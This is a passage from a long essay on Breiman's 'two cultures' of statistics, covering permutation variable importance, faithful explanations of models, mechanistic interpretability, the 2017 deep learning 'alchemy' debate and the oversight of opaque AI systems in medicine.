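The regression on variable 12 alone counts even more against his conclusion. It made fewer errors than the regression on all 19 variables and only about two more than a forest using the same variable. Adding the other 18 variables can hurt a logistic regression only because their coefficients have to be estimated, here from just 32 deaths. This is overfitting, and statisticians already had remedies for it in 2001, such as a penalty on large coefficients. A penalized logistic regression is still a data model, and Breiman did not try one. His plots suggest that it might have done well, since the forest's estimated probability of death changed almost linearly with each of the two variables.

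In Breiman's favor, the forest handled all 19 variables without a penalty, and he used it to identify variable 12. But he seems to have chosen that variable after a run on all 155 patients, which would make the one-variable results look slightly too good.

### Efron asks what "important" means

Breiman pointed out that variable 12 or 17 appeared in seven of the ten bootstrap samples listed in Diaconis and Efron's article, to support his view that the two variables stood in for each other. Efron replied that in the whole study, one or the other appeared in 60% of the samples, while variable 19 appeared in 59%. If the pair had provided "virtually all" of the predictive capability, as Breiman wrote, one would expect it to appear much more often than variable 19.

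Efron then asked in what sense any of these variables was important. In the public data file, variable 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and variable 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Ascites and low albumin can both be signs of a failing liver. They help a doctor judge which patients are likely to die, but the forest cannot show whether raising a patient's albumin would prevent death. Breiman admitted that the meaning of importance had puzzled him "on and off for quite a while". He wrote that statisticians had always defined it by some procedure, and that his own definition was based on prediction.

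Breiman's second medical example went wrong because he misread a column of the data. His data on 345 patients included five blood tests, a record of drinking, and a column that he took to show how severe their liver trouble was. A forest predicted this column with an error of 28%. It also gave him a measure of how similar two patients are, based on how the trees sort them. He used this measure to find two groups among the supposedly severe cases, one with high scores on three of the blood tests and one with low scores. But the archive that distributes the data now warns that the column is not a diagnosis. The researchers who collected the data had used it to divide the patients into a training set and a test set, which the forest's error rate could not have revealed.

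### Two variables that share the credit

Take again the example in which $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$ and $x_2$ has no effect on $y$ but a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. The noise and both inputs have variance 1. A forest's trees will often use $x_2$ at splits where the random choice of variables has left out $x_1$. To keep the arithmetic simple, take a model that relies on both equally and predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Its expected squared error is 1.005. If we shuffle $x_1$, the prediction uses an unrelated value $x_1'$, and the error becomes

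$$1 + E\left[\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1'\right)^2\right] = 1 + (1 + 0.25 - 0.99) + 0.25 = 1.51.$$

The other entries follow in the same way:

| Variable | Error after shuffling it | Error of the best linear model without it |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| $x_2$ | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Shuffling makes the variables look equally important, although only $x_1$ affects $y$. Refitting the model without one variable at a time makes both look almost unimportant, because each can replace the other. Both results are valid, because shuffling measures how much this particular model relies on a variable, while refitting measures how much less accurately a forecaster could predict $y$ without it.

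The second column supports Hoadley's objection that an equally accurate model may omit an important variable. Efron's prostate cancer forest does too. Gene 1031 had the highest importance score, but when Efron deleted it, the forest's test errors fell from one to zero. Hoadley still liked Breiman's measure, and suggested that his company might use it to favor models in which no variable is much more important than the rest, because any variable's relation to the response may change.

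Rudin recommends her group's newer Rashomon Importance Distribution, which finds all the good models (the Rashomon set) for each of many bootstrap samples and reports how a variable's importance varies across these models. This partly answers Hoadley, but deciding whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ affects $y$ would still take more data, or an experiment that changes one without the other.

### Pregnant men and hot December days

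Shuffling can also create cases that could not exist. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found two reasons why a forest's importance scores favor correlated variables. The trees tend to select such variables, and shuffling then raises their scores further by breaking their links with the other variables. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain the second effect with a model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model was not trained on any pregnant men, so its errors on them depend on how it extrapolates.

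They tested their explanation on simulated data with ten inputs and a known linear equation. Inputs 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, and input 9 had 1.2. When the inputs were independent, forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above inputs 3 to 5, and often above input 9. Linear regression kept the correct order. This comparison favors regression, since the true equation was linear. But shuffling the inputs of the true equation also gave the correct order, so the error came from how the flexible models extrapolated.

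Others defend the original measure for some uses. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, a 2010 simulation study, found no bias when none of the variables was related to the outcome. When some were, correlated variables received a larger share of the importance. The study argues that this can be useful in genetics, where a group of correlated markers may help researchers find the variant that matters. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* likewise calls high scores for variables with no effect of their own "not outright wrong", because a variable can be informative by itself but add nothing once the others are known. Still, someone used to regression coefficients would not expect such scores. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organs, notes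 that importance can also come out too low when different combinations of variables support the same prediction, as in Efron's gene data.

Strobl and colleagues address this by shuffling a variable only in ways that preserve its relation to the variables correlated with it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) develops new restrictions of this kind, so that shuffling does not create impossible cases, such as retired children or people who finished school before they were born. In its tests, the restricted measures were much better at identifying the variables that had generated the data.

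Fitting a new model to altered data avoids testing the old model on impossible cases, but the analyst still has to choose a sensible alteration. Mentch and Hooker worked on a study of whether daily temperature affects the autumn migration of tree swallows, using 25,727 records from birdwatchers at six wildlife refuges. Temperature follows the calendar so closely that shuffling it would have produced hot December days and cold August ones. They therefore replaced each temperature with its difference from the average for that date and place, shuffled the differences, and grew new decision trees. Comparing these with the original trees gave strong evidence of an effect at four of the refuges.

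Mentch and Hooker also report that adding columns of pure noise to the data can make a forest more accurate, because the noise restrains overfitting. A test that compares forests with and without those columns will correctly find that they help prediction, although they contain no information about the response. A variable can therefore be useful for prediction without being part of nature's mechanism. Mentch and Hooker conclude that the question that had annoyed Breiman, "What's the model for the data?", becomes essential when someone asks about the world instead of the algorithm.

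### Trees that kept the clients happy

Permutation importance is at least computed from the forest that makes the predictions. The money manager who picked stocks with neural networks showed clients decision trees fitted to the networks, because it "keeps them happy". An explanation tested only by whether it satisfies its audience is merely reassuring, because a faithful one has to be right about the model that makes the decisions.

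*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the company Guide Labs, turns faithfulness into two conditions. The first is agreement: the explanation must predict what happens to the model's output when someone changes an input or something inside the model. If the output changes by $\Delta$ and the explanation implied a change of $\hat\Delta$, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for such changes. Otherwise the test measures extrapolation, as it does with pregnant men.

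A client's tree could match the network on nearly every past stock and still misrepresent how the network works. Suppose the network relies on $x_1$ and the tree on $x_2$, and the two variables again have a correlation of 0.99. The network and the tree will usually recommend the same stocks. But if $x_2$ changes alone, the tree implies a new recommendation while the network's stays the same. The trees might have been faithful to the network, but nothing in the manager's story shows that anyone checked.

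### Explanations added after training

Most methods for explaining neural networks, like the manager's, start from a finished model. One method replaces a word in the input with a blank or a random word and measures how the output changes. This has the same weakness as shuffling, because the model may never have been trained on such an input. Another method calculates how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. This sensitivity may differ from the effect of removing the input altogether, unless the model's response is nearly linear over the whole change.

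A third method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as whether a sentence is about sport from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Guide Labs cites studies in which probes recovered grammatical information even from networks with randomized representations. A language model can also write out its reasoning before answering. These steps may be useful, but ordinary training does not ensure that they describe the computation that produced the answer.

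Guide Labs has an interest in this criticism because it builds an alternative. It accepts that each of these methods can succeed, but its main point is that they come without a guarantee. For instance, a user may learn something reliable about the model by removing a word that often goes missing in ordinary text. But the user has to check agreement and validity for each kind of question, which the manager's clients could not do.

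### A language model built around concepts

Guide Labs tried to build the two conditions into training. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring hidden words in text. Because training includes inputs with missing words, hiding a word later is a fair way to find out how much it mattered. The company also compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or a formal tone, and labeled over a trillion words and word fragments of text with them. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal state through these concepts. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible output word $y$ is then an exact sum,

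$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for.

In an invented example, the model's score for the word "goal" is 4.5, the sum of 3.0 from the concept "football", 0.5 from "news reporting" and a remainder of 1.0. Removing the football contribution lowers the score to exactly 1.5. The explanation agrees with the model because the model computes the score by adding these contributions. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

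The sum resembles one of Hoadley's scorecards, except that people designed the scorecards' characteristics, whereas a large network computes Steerling's concepts. A user can see that "football" raised the score without knowing how the network decided that the text was about football. A label can also be incomplete, as in Guide Labs' example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Changing that concept would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but a user relying on the label wouldn't know that the gender information had changed too. The company therefore claims interpretability only for specified questions, not for every part of the model.

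Breiman would have asked how accurate Steerling is. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size whose developers used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The company's measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. These results are evidence against the assumption that a language model must be opaque to work well, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest models, which are far larger than those tested.

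### Reverse-engineering a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability also starts from a trained network, but it tries to find the internal computations that produce the network's behavior. Breiman thought the analyst's black box was only slightly less inscrutable than nature's. But a network has a large advantage over nature as an object of study, because researchers can record every number inside it and change any of them.

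A mechanistic explanation describes the algorithm that produces a network's behavior and where in the network it runs. Researchers can first look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and then work out what its units compute. They can also start with a candidate algorithm and search for units that match its steps. A demanding way to test a match is to run the network on one input, replace the chosen units' values with those from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm implies.

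Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass. They trained a network on XOR, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

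"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found 85 circuits in one neural network that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its units were doing, for a total of 45,543. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, the paper found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including matches for both. The evidence could not determine which algorithm the network used or which part of the network carried it out.

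Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training one network on several rules at once reduced the number of interpretations, probably because less of the network was free to vary, but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

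The totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately. The matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Unlike the Rashomon effect, this problem arises with a single model. Researchers can inspect every part of that model, yet incompatible explanations of it still pass the usual tests.

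### Is one good explanation enough?

In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one because it uses one more unit. They see more promise in stricter tests, which would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and include a justification for whatever it leaves out. Another proposal is to judge explanations by several independent criteria, as neuroscientists do.

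A pragmatic reply is that an explanation need only help people predict and control the model. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's internal values can activate normally dormant pathways, so that an experiment seems to confirm a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use. Wu and colleagues answered on pragmatic grounds in 2024 that their method's explanations still allowed them to predict and manipulate the model. Physicists likewise use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

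This reply applies Breiman's standard to explanations, so Cox's objection applies too. Two physical theories are interchangeable if they agree on every possible experiment, but two explanations of a network may agree only on the changes researchers have tried. In the example with correlated inputs, "the model uses $x_1$" and "the model uses $x_2$" are equally good explanations until someone changes one input alone. The pragmatic view is therefore sound when the tests include the kinds of change users will make.

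Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so it is uncertain how far the XOR results apply to one. Méloux and colleagues accept that a large model may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. A popular tool for large models is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used it on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behavior.

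The features an autoencoder finds can be useful for steering a model even if another set would work as well. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders trained from different random seeds found different features. Partly random autoencoders also matched fully trained ones on two standard tests, one for reading information from the features and one for editing the model through them. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

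## How far the deep learning dispute repeated the one in statistics

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a particular trained network computes. In his 1995 essay "Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS", Breiman asked a more general question, why the methods for training networks work at all. NIPS was the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, which had won him over to neural networks. At the 2017 conference, a speaker compared machine learning to alchemy and set off the best-known round of the rigor debate.

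### Breiman's complaint about theorems

Breiman noticed that the papers he refereed contained more and more mathematical theory. He did not think machine learning needed this theory to develop, and he disliked what it had done to statistics. According to *Leo Breiman quote about statisticians* (2010), the statistician David Hand quoted Breiman's complaint that in statistics "everyone wants to be a theorist" at a data-mining conference in 1997. Breiman blamed this partly on envy of the sciences that rest on mathematics.

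Breiman granted that theory can reassure people who already know that a method works, show them why it works, give them a new method, or suggest something worth trying. But his list of theories that had been useful was very short, perhaps because it is hard to write down reasonable mathematical models of complex data. One theory on the list was that of spectral analysis, which breaks a time series such as daily temperature into cycles of different lengths. Norbert Wiener and others had worked out the mathematics, but it reached statistics only after John Tukey's informal work on estimating the cycles from data.

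He was just as impatient with fashion. The panacea of the day, he wrote, was a neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the error. He wanted fewer theorems, fewer fads and more inquiry, by which he meant any sensible effort to find out what is going on. Simulations counted, as did comparisons of methods and simplified analogies like the Ising model, a physicist's toy model of magnetism. He listed four questions about neural networks to which he had heard conflicting answers:

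- Why don't networks with very many parameters overfit?
- How many parameters do they effectively have?
- Why doesn't backpropagation end up at a poor solution?
- When should training stop?

In the two-cultures paper six years later, Breiman still scorned the theory in statistics journals, which he thought did little for people who work with data. But he praised theory about algorithms, such as Vapnik's bounds on prediction error, which had led to support vector machines. Breiman wanted something similar for boosting, which was very accurate although no theory for samples of a realistic size explained why. He had used "My kingdom for some good theory" as a section heading in a 2000 paper.

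Efron thought statisticians had already begun to supply it. He named an analysis of boosting by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani as an example of what statisticians do best. Breiman cited the same work only as another way to grow a forest.

Breiman's two statements about theory are compatible. He objected to theorems that assume a model of the data and to theorems written for prestige, but he wanted to know why successful methods work. Olshen, who co-wrote the CART book with him, was less impatient with mathematics. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Olshen called the attitude of the 2001 paper unfortunate and said he preferred Cox's approach and crisp mathematical formulations.

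### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a ten-year-old paper on using random features to speed up kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines. In the acceptance talk, which the two had written together, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in fields such as metallurgy and glassmaking, but he did not want systems for health care or public debate to depend on methods nobody understood. Rahimi and Recht asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain the tools researchers use every day.

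In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who then led Facebook's AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but argued that engineers almost always build first. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice. He compared using only methods with good theory to looking for lost keys under a streetlight after losing them elsewhere. LeCun wrote that Rahimi should work on the theory if he was unhappy with it.

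Recht was already investigating why existing methods do well, without proposing a better one. He co-authored the 2016 paper on the random-label experiment, and he later led work with the same aim on a new ImageNet test set.

LeCun's examples show that engineers can get a long way without a theory, but not that a theory adds little once it arrives. He also left out cases where the theory came first, such as the support vector machine. He had a low opinion of the methods that came with guarantees and described some of them as "glorified template matching".

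### A better score is not an explanation

In 2001 Breiman and Cox disagreed about whether statisticians should choose between models by their predictive accuracy. By 2017 both sides of the deep learning dispute accepted that the methods predicted well. Rahimi and Recht complained that researchers could not tell from a good score why a method had achieved it.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses batch normalization as an example, as Rahimi had in his talk. This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training, and it improved results so much that it became standard. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way the inputs to each layer keep changing as earlier layers learn, but they never specified how to measure the change. Another paper had already repeated this explanation as well known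 by the time later work suggested that it might be wrong.

Readers of the batch normalization paper made a mistake similar to the one in Breiman's salary example. They took a better result as evidence of how networks learn, much as readers of the salary study took a significant coefficient as evidence of how the university set pay. A method can improve results even when the researchers who developed it are wrong about why it works.

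Researchers often don't know which of their changes caused an improvement. They can find out with an ablation, removing one component at a time and measuring the effect. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study in which Melis and colleagues examined a series of published improvements in language modeling. Researchers had credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the designs equally well, a standard one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Researchers inside machine learning had now documented Efron's rule that new methods always look better than old ones.

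The post *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics* (2018) quotes the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, who made a similar point in statistical language. He treated getting a deep learning method to work on a data set as a test of the idea behind it. He argued that this test has very low power, because researchers adjust the settings by hand, stop training at a convenient moment, and report the best of several experiments. A wrong idea therefore has a good chance of passing. Breiman had made the same complaint about goodness-of-fit tests.

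The desire to look like a theorist also persisted in deep learning. Early in Lipton's doctorate, a more experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because equations impress reviewers. Lipton and Steinhardt call the result "mathiness". Their examples include the paper that introduced Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. The paper contained a theorem about convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Neural networks do not have such a surface, so the theorem had little bearing on Adam's main use, and other researchers later found that its proof was wrong. In the terms of Breiman's essay, people had taken comfort from the theorem, but they went on using Adam without it because the method worked.

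### Did the demand for guarantees set neural networks back?

Breiman and LeCun both thought that a preference for theory had kept their fields from useful work. Breiman wrote that statisticians' insistence on data models had kept them from working on problems such as speech and image recognition. Kass, who disagrees with much of Breiman's paper, also thinks that statistical training makes people too cautious. LeCun wrote that machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. Researchers turned to convex methods, for which they had proofs.

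Breiman's 1995 essay supports part of this account, since he had seen the emphasis on theory grow at LeCun's own conference. But his 2001 paper gives another reason for the move away from neural networks. He reported that support vector machines had proved more accurate, as they had on the ZIP Code digits, and were beginning to replace neural networks.

The data sets of the time may also have been too small for neural networks to perform well. Xihong Lin of Harvard said at a 2024 meeting of statisticians that deep learning often did worse than existing methods until ImageNet provided enough labeled pictures (recorded in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI*, Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The demand for guarantees may have prolonged the neglect of neural networks, but someone who cared only about test scores also had grounds to switch to other methods in 2001. LeCun's case is strongest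 against those who stopped working on neural networks altogether, because a method that does worse than its rivals on current data may outperform them when there is ten times as much.

### Nature and the algorithm

In 2001 Breiman and Cox disagreed about whether an analyst should try to describe what happens inside the black box of nature, for example how a disease leads to death. The 2017 dispute was about deep learning researchers' understanding of their own method. They had written the training program and could read every weight in the network, but they could not explain why the trained network worked on new cases.

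This difference affects what critics can reasonably ask for. A researcher who wants to know whether batch normalization matters can train the same network with and without it, as many times as the budget allows, whereas Breiman could not change one blood test result in 155 hepatitis patients and observe what happened to them. Cox wanted a model of the underlying process, which often required assumptions that could not be checked against the data. Rahimi and Recht mostly asked for feasible experiments, although these become expensive for the largest models.

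The critics of deep learning were also closer to the work they criticized than Cox was. Cox spoke for mainstream statistics against a culture he had not joined. Rahimi and Recht, by contrast, had just won a prize for an algorithm, and Lipton and Steinhardt describe their paper as self-criticism by insiders and take several bad examples from their own work. Efron, who admired the new algorithms but wanted theory to guard against fads, is their closest counterpart in 2001.

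Breiman's 1995 essay gives some support to each side of the 2017 exchange. LeCun could have quoted it against anyone who thought that progress depends on theorems. But Breiman aimed the sentence about panaceas at networks trained by backpropagation, LeCun's specialty, and Rahimi and Recht would have welcomed answers to the four questions. Breiman also wanted researchers to run simulations and compare methods, much as Rahimi and Recht did. On balance, the essay is closer to the alchemy talk than to LeCun's reply, because Breiman mainly asks for more effort to understand methods that already work.

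### Influence, common cause or resemblance

Calling Breiman a precursor of the debate over rigor in deep learning could mean that he influenced it, that the same conditions produced it and the earlier dispute in statistics, or that the two are merely similar.

There is little direct evidence that the dispute in statistics influenced the one in deep learning. Hand's tutorial shows that Breiman's 1995 essay was circulating among data miners within two years. But LeCun's reply doesn't mention Breiman, and Lipton and Steinhardt trace their kind of criticism to Drew McDermott, who in 1976 scolded artificial intelligence researchers for lacking self-discipline. They add that similar discussions recurred in each of the next three decades.

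The question of overfitting was first on Breiman's list, and Communications of the ACM describes it as having "come to animate the theory of deep learning". Recht's work on it is still weak evidence that he got it from Breiman, because anyone with statistical training is likely to think of it independently. When ChatGPT appeared, for example, Lin's first reaction was that the model must be overfitting, on the assumption that it had far more parameters than data.

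There is a better case that the two disputes had common causes. In both periods, test sets let people measure how well a method worked without understanding why, and faster computers and larger data sets made the results more impressive. Theorems and new methods with the best scores also brought more prestige than careful studies of old methods. These conditions are enough to explain Breiman's complaints about theorems and fads in 1995 and Lipton and Steinhardt's complaints about mathiness and untested improvements in 2018.

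Breiman's argument had a precedent. In 2021, He and Wang pointed out that Tukey had called data analysis "intrinsically an empirical science" almost 60 years earlier. The two disputes are most alike in what critics said about the misuse of theory and least alike in what they wanted in its place.

### What statisticians concluded in 2021

On the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's paper, several statisticians compared its argument with the rise of deep learning. Bradic and Zhu titled a section "Breiman was right" and called deep learning's success perhaps the culmination of what he had advocated. They exaggerate in saying that people in his day did not use neural networks for predictive accuracy, since that use had impressed him in 1992.

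They also see two ways deep learning departs from Breiman's work. Breiman gave each tree in a forest a different sample of the data, whereas a neural network is usually trained on the same cases more than a hundred times. He also favored learning without a model, whereas a network with far more weights than cases could be described as an extreme kind of model.

Their main concern is that researchers now use such algorithms for more than prediction. In simulations where the true effect of a treatment was 1, they used random forests to predict both the outcome and who would receive the treatment. They then combined the predictions in a standard formula designed to tolerate errors in one of the two. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of the runs. These are the actual percentages:

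| Simulation | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 6,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables | 83.5% | 89.5% | 94% |
| 20 variables | 56.6% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 200 variables (a different design) | 18.5% | 7% | 0.1% |

With 200 variables, more data made the estimates agree more closely with one another, but around the wrong value. Bradic and Zhu suspected that forests learn too slowly for the formula but said that the reasons were unknown. They could see the failure only because they had chosen the true effect. An analyst with real data would have seen a narrow interval and no sign that the estimate was wrong. This is a strong argument for studying how algorithms behave, even for someone who shares Breiman's dislike of theorems.

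He and Wang think the two kinds of model are no longer easy to tell apart, because statisticians often use a data model only to derive a procedure and then check that the procedure still works when the model is wrong. They consider knowledge of the subject more important than the choice of culture. Their examples of failure include Google Flu Trends, which tried to track influenza from searches, and IBM's Watson system, which gave advice on cancer, but they don't take these as arguments against either kind of model.

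Mentch and Hooker accept "Breiman won" as a fair simple summary of the dispute in statistics. But the theory that statisticians later built around his random forests also showed the limits of judging models by prediction alone. Mentch and Hooker urge statisticians to study deep learning in the same way.

### The 2024 town hall

By the time of the meeting that Donoho and colleagues recorded, the panelists were mostly discussing whether statistics could keep up. Eric Xing, a machine learning researcher, went further than Breiman had, telling statisticians that understanding is "subjective and insubstantial" unless it leads to a prediction or a discovery. Large language models had succeeded with few assumptions about their data, little knowledge of linguistics and much untidy engineering. Xing said that a winemaker with a reliable inherited recipe may know as much about making wine as a chemist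 does, and that someone who has safely poured a glass of water 100 times does not need the equations of fluid dynamics to prove that they can do it.

A statistician can calculate how much the 100 pours without a spill prove. If the true spill rate were 3%, a run of 100 without a spill would still happen about one time in twenty, so the record cannot rule out a rate close to 3%. It is also no evidence about pouring on a moving train. This uncertainty hardly matters for a glass of water, but for a system that makes a million decisions a day it allows for as many as 30,000 errors daily, and a theory that predicted when they occur would be useful.

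Xing still left a place for theory, saying that those who love it should explain "big, consequential phenomena", such as how much data and computing power a real AI system needs to reach a given level of performance. Breiman would probably have agreed. Donoho called nearly all of Xing's points "solid gold" and said that statisticians were in denial about them.

Other panelists put more weight on what statisticians already do well. Abel Rodriguez pointed to their attention to uncertainty and to how data are collected, though he admitted that they are weaker at thinking about systems that run repeatedly without an expert in charge. Dan Nettleton wanted statisticians to use their experience with experimental design and quality control to monitor AI systems. He also compared the profession to one of Breiman's random forests, which works only because its trees differ. He argued that statisticians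 should share a smaller core of knowledge so that together they can cover more subjects.

Lin described the engineers' approach as making a thing work first and finding out why later, and reminded the audience that Cox, Breiman's firmest opponent in 2001, had done the same. The survival model that made Cox's name relied on a new quantity, the partial likelihood, which he trusted by intuition. The formal theory came about ten years later.

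### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious recent case for theory. They accept that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They think the mysteries may be deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. But they argue that a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it describes how a network's weights move during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces.

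Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a response equals $s$ times an input of variance 1, and a two-layer network with one weight per layer predicts it as $abx$. Let $u = ab$ be the strength the network has learned so far. If $a$ and $b$ start equal and training takes very small steps to reduce half the average squared error, $u$ grows at the rate $2u(s-u)$, which gives

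$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

where $u_0$ is its starting value. The growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and a strong pattern takes off much sooner than a weak one. With $u_0 = 0.001$, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.5, but it needs until time 11 to learn half of a pattern of strength 0.25. At time 6 it has learned 99% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one.

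In a single-layer model, by contrast, a weight that starts at zero equals $s(1-e^{-t})$ at time $t$, so at any moment the model has learned the same share of both patterns.

This calculation bears on Breiman's question about when to stop training. If the weak patterns in the data are mostly noise, stopping at time 6 leaves out nearly all the noise. The calculation also explains how a network can avoid using all its flexibility. Real networks are not linear, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but researchers can check whether these networks also learn strong patterns first.

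Simple regularities in large networks are further evidence. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers add data, parameters or computing power, and developers use them to decide how to spend a budget. Another regularity concerns the curvature $\lambda$ of the error surface, which measures how sharply the error rises on either side of a minimum. On a simple bowl-shaped surface, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, so training diverges if $\lambda$ is more than $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1. In many experiments, the curvature of a real network rises to about this limit and then stays near it, a behavior known as the edge of stability.

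Simon and colleagues also cite the limits in which a network becomes infinitely wide or deep, which make it easier to analyze, and behavior that recurs across different networks. Other research explains how the right training settings change with a network's size, so engineers can tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. This result is the best evidence that theory can already save people work.

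The program is closer to what Breiman wanted in 1995 than to the theory he complained about. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of what typical networks do, and care less about worst-case guarantees. They say the theory must make claims that experiments can refute. They compare their solvable examples to the Ising model, which was Breiman's own example of a useful analogy.

### Can it be done, and is it worth doing?

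Simon and colleagues reject the view that networks are too complicated for a theory. They argue that nothing about training is hidden, because researchers know the equation that updates the weights and can record every number at every step, an advantage few sciences have. The difficulty is that so many parts interact, and physics has often dealt with this by describing averages instead of every particle. They do not expect a theory to cover everything a network does, and they compare such a theory to a map as large as the world.

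They answer those who think theory unnecessary with LeCun's own examples. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain far more than steam engines. Airplanes came before much of aerodynamics, which then helped engineers design better ones. LeCun used this history to excuse the lack of a theory, but they read it as a reason to expect one and to work on it. They also hope a theory will help people regulate AI systems, since it is hard to regulate something nobody can clearly describe.

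Breiman's doubt is still the most serious. He suspected that theory had done so little because complex data are hard to model, and Simon and colleagues concede that real data have "defied simple characterization". The two-layer example can be solved because its data are simple. Nobody has a comparably simple description of English text or photographs, and a theory of learning that leaves out the training data may miss much that matters.

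A scaling law is an empirical curve that researchers fit to past results, so it has the strengths and limits of any algorithmic model. It can forecast the next model's average error without explaining it, and it may fail if the next model differs from earlier ones. Two networks with the same average error can also rely on different clues, as the pneumonia detectors and the 50 copies of an image classifier showed, and researchers cannot use a scaling law to tell them apart.

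The comparison with physics also depends on the object of study staying the same, as the planets did for Newton, whereas engineers can replace a network's design or training method within a few years. Simon and colleagues answer that designs have been converging and that the same behavior keeps appearing across them. They have also set goals by which others can judge the program. One is to greatly reduce engineers' trial-and-error tuning. If a theory failed to do that, daily practice would remain much as Rahimi described it in 2017.

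## What opaque models mean for oversight

Developers release AI systems before there is a theory of deep learning, so hospitals, banks and regulators have to judge systems that nobody can fully explain. When such a system passes its tests, an overseer may conclude that its error rate on similar cases is probably low. Concluding that it is safe to use requires further assumptions, which people have debated most carefully in medicine.

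### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the demand for explainable AI holds machines to a standard that medicine does not meet. The standard suits structural engineering, where the theory of loads and materials is complete enough for engineers to explain why a bridge will stand. Few medical theories are that complete. Doctors rely on aspirin and lithium because patients benefit, though they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked and are still unsure, after half a century of use, why lithium steadies mood.

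London adds that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses got more cancer, and died more often, than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had reason to expect each of them to work.

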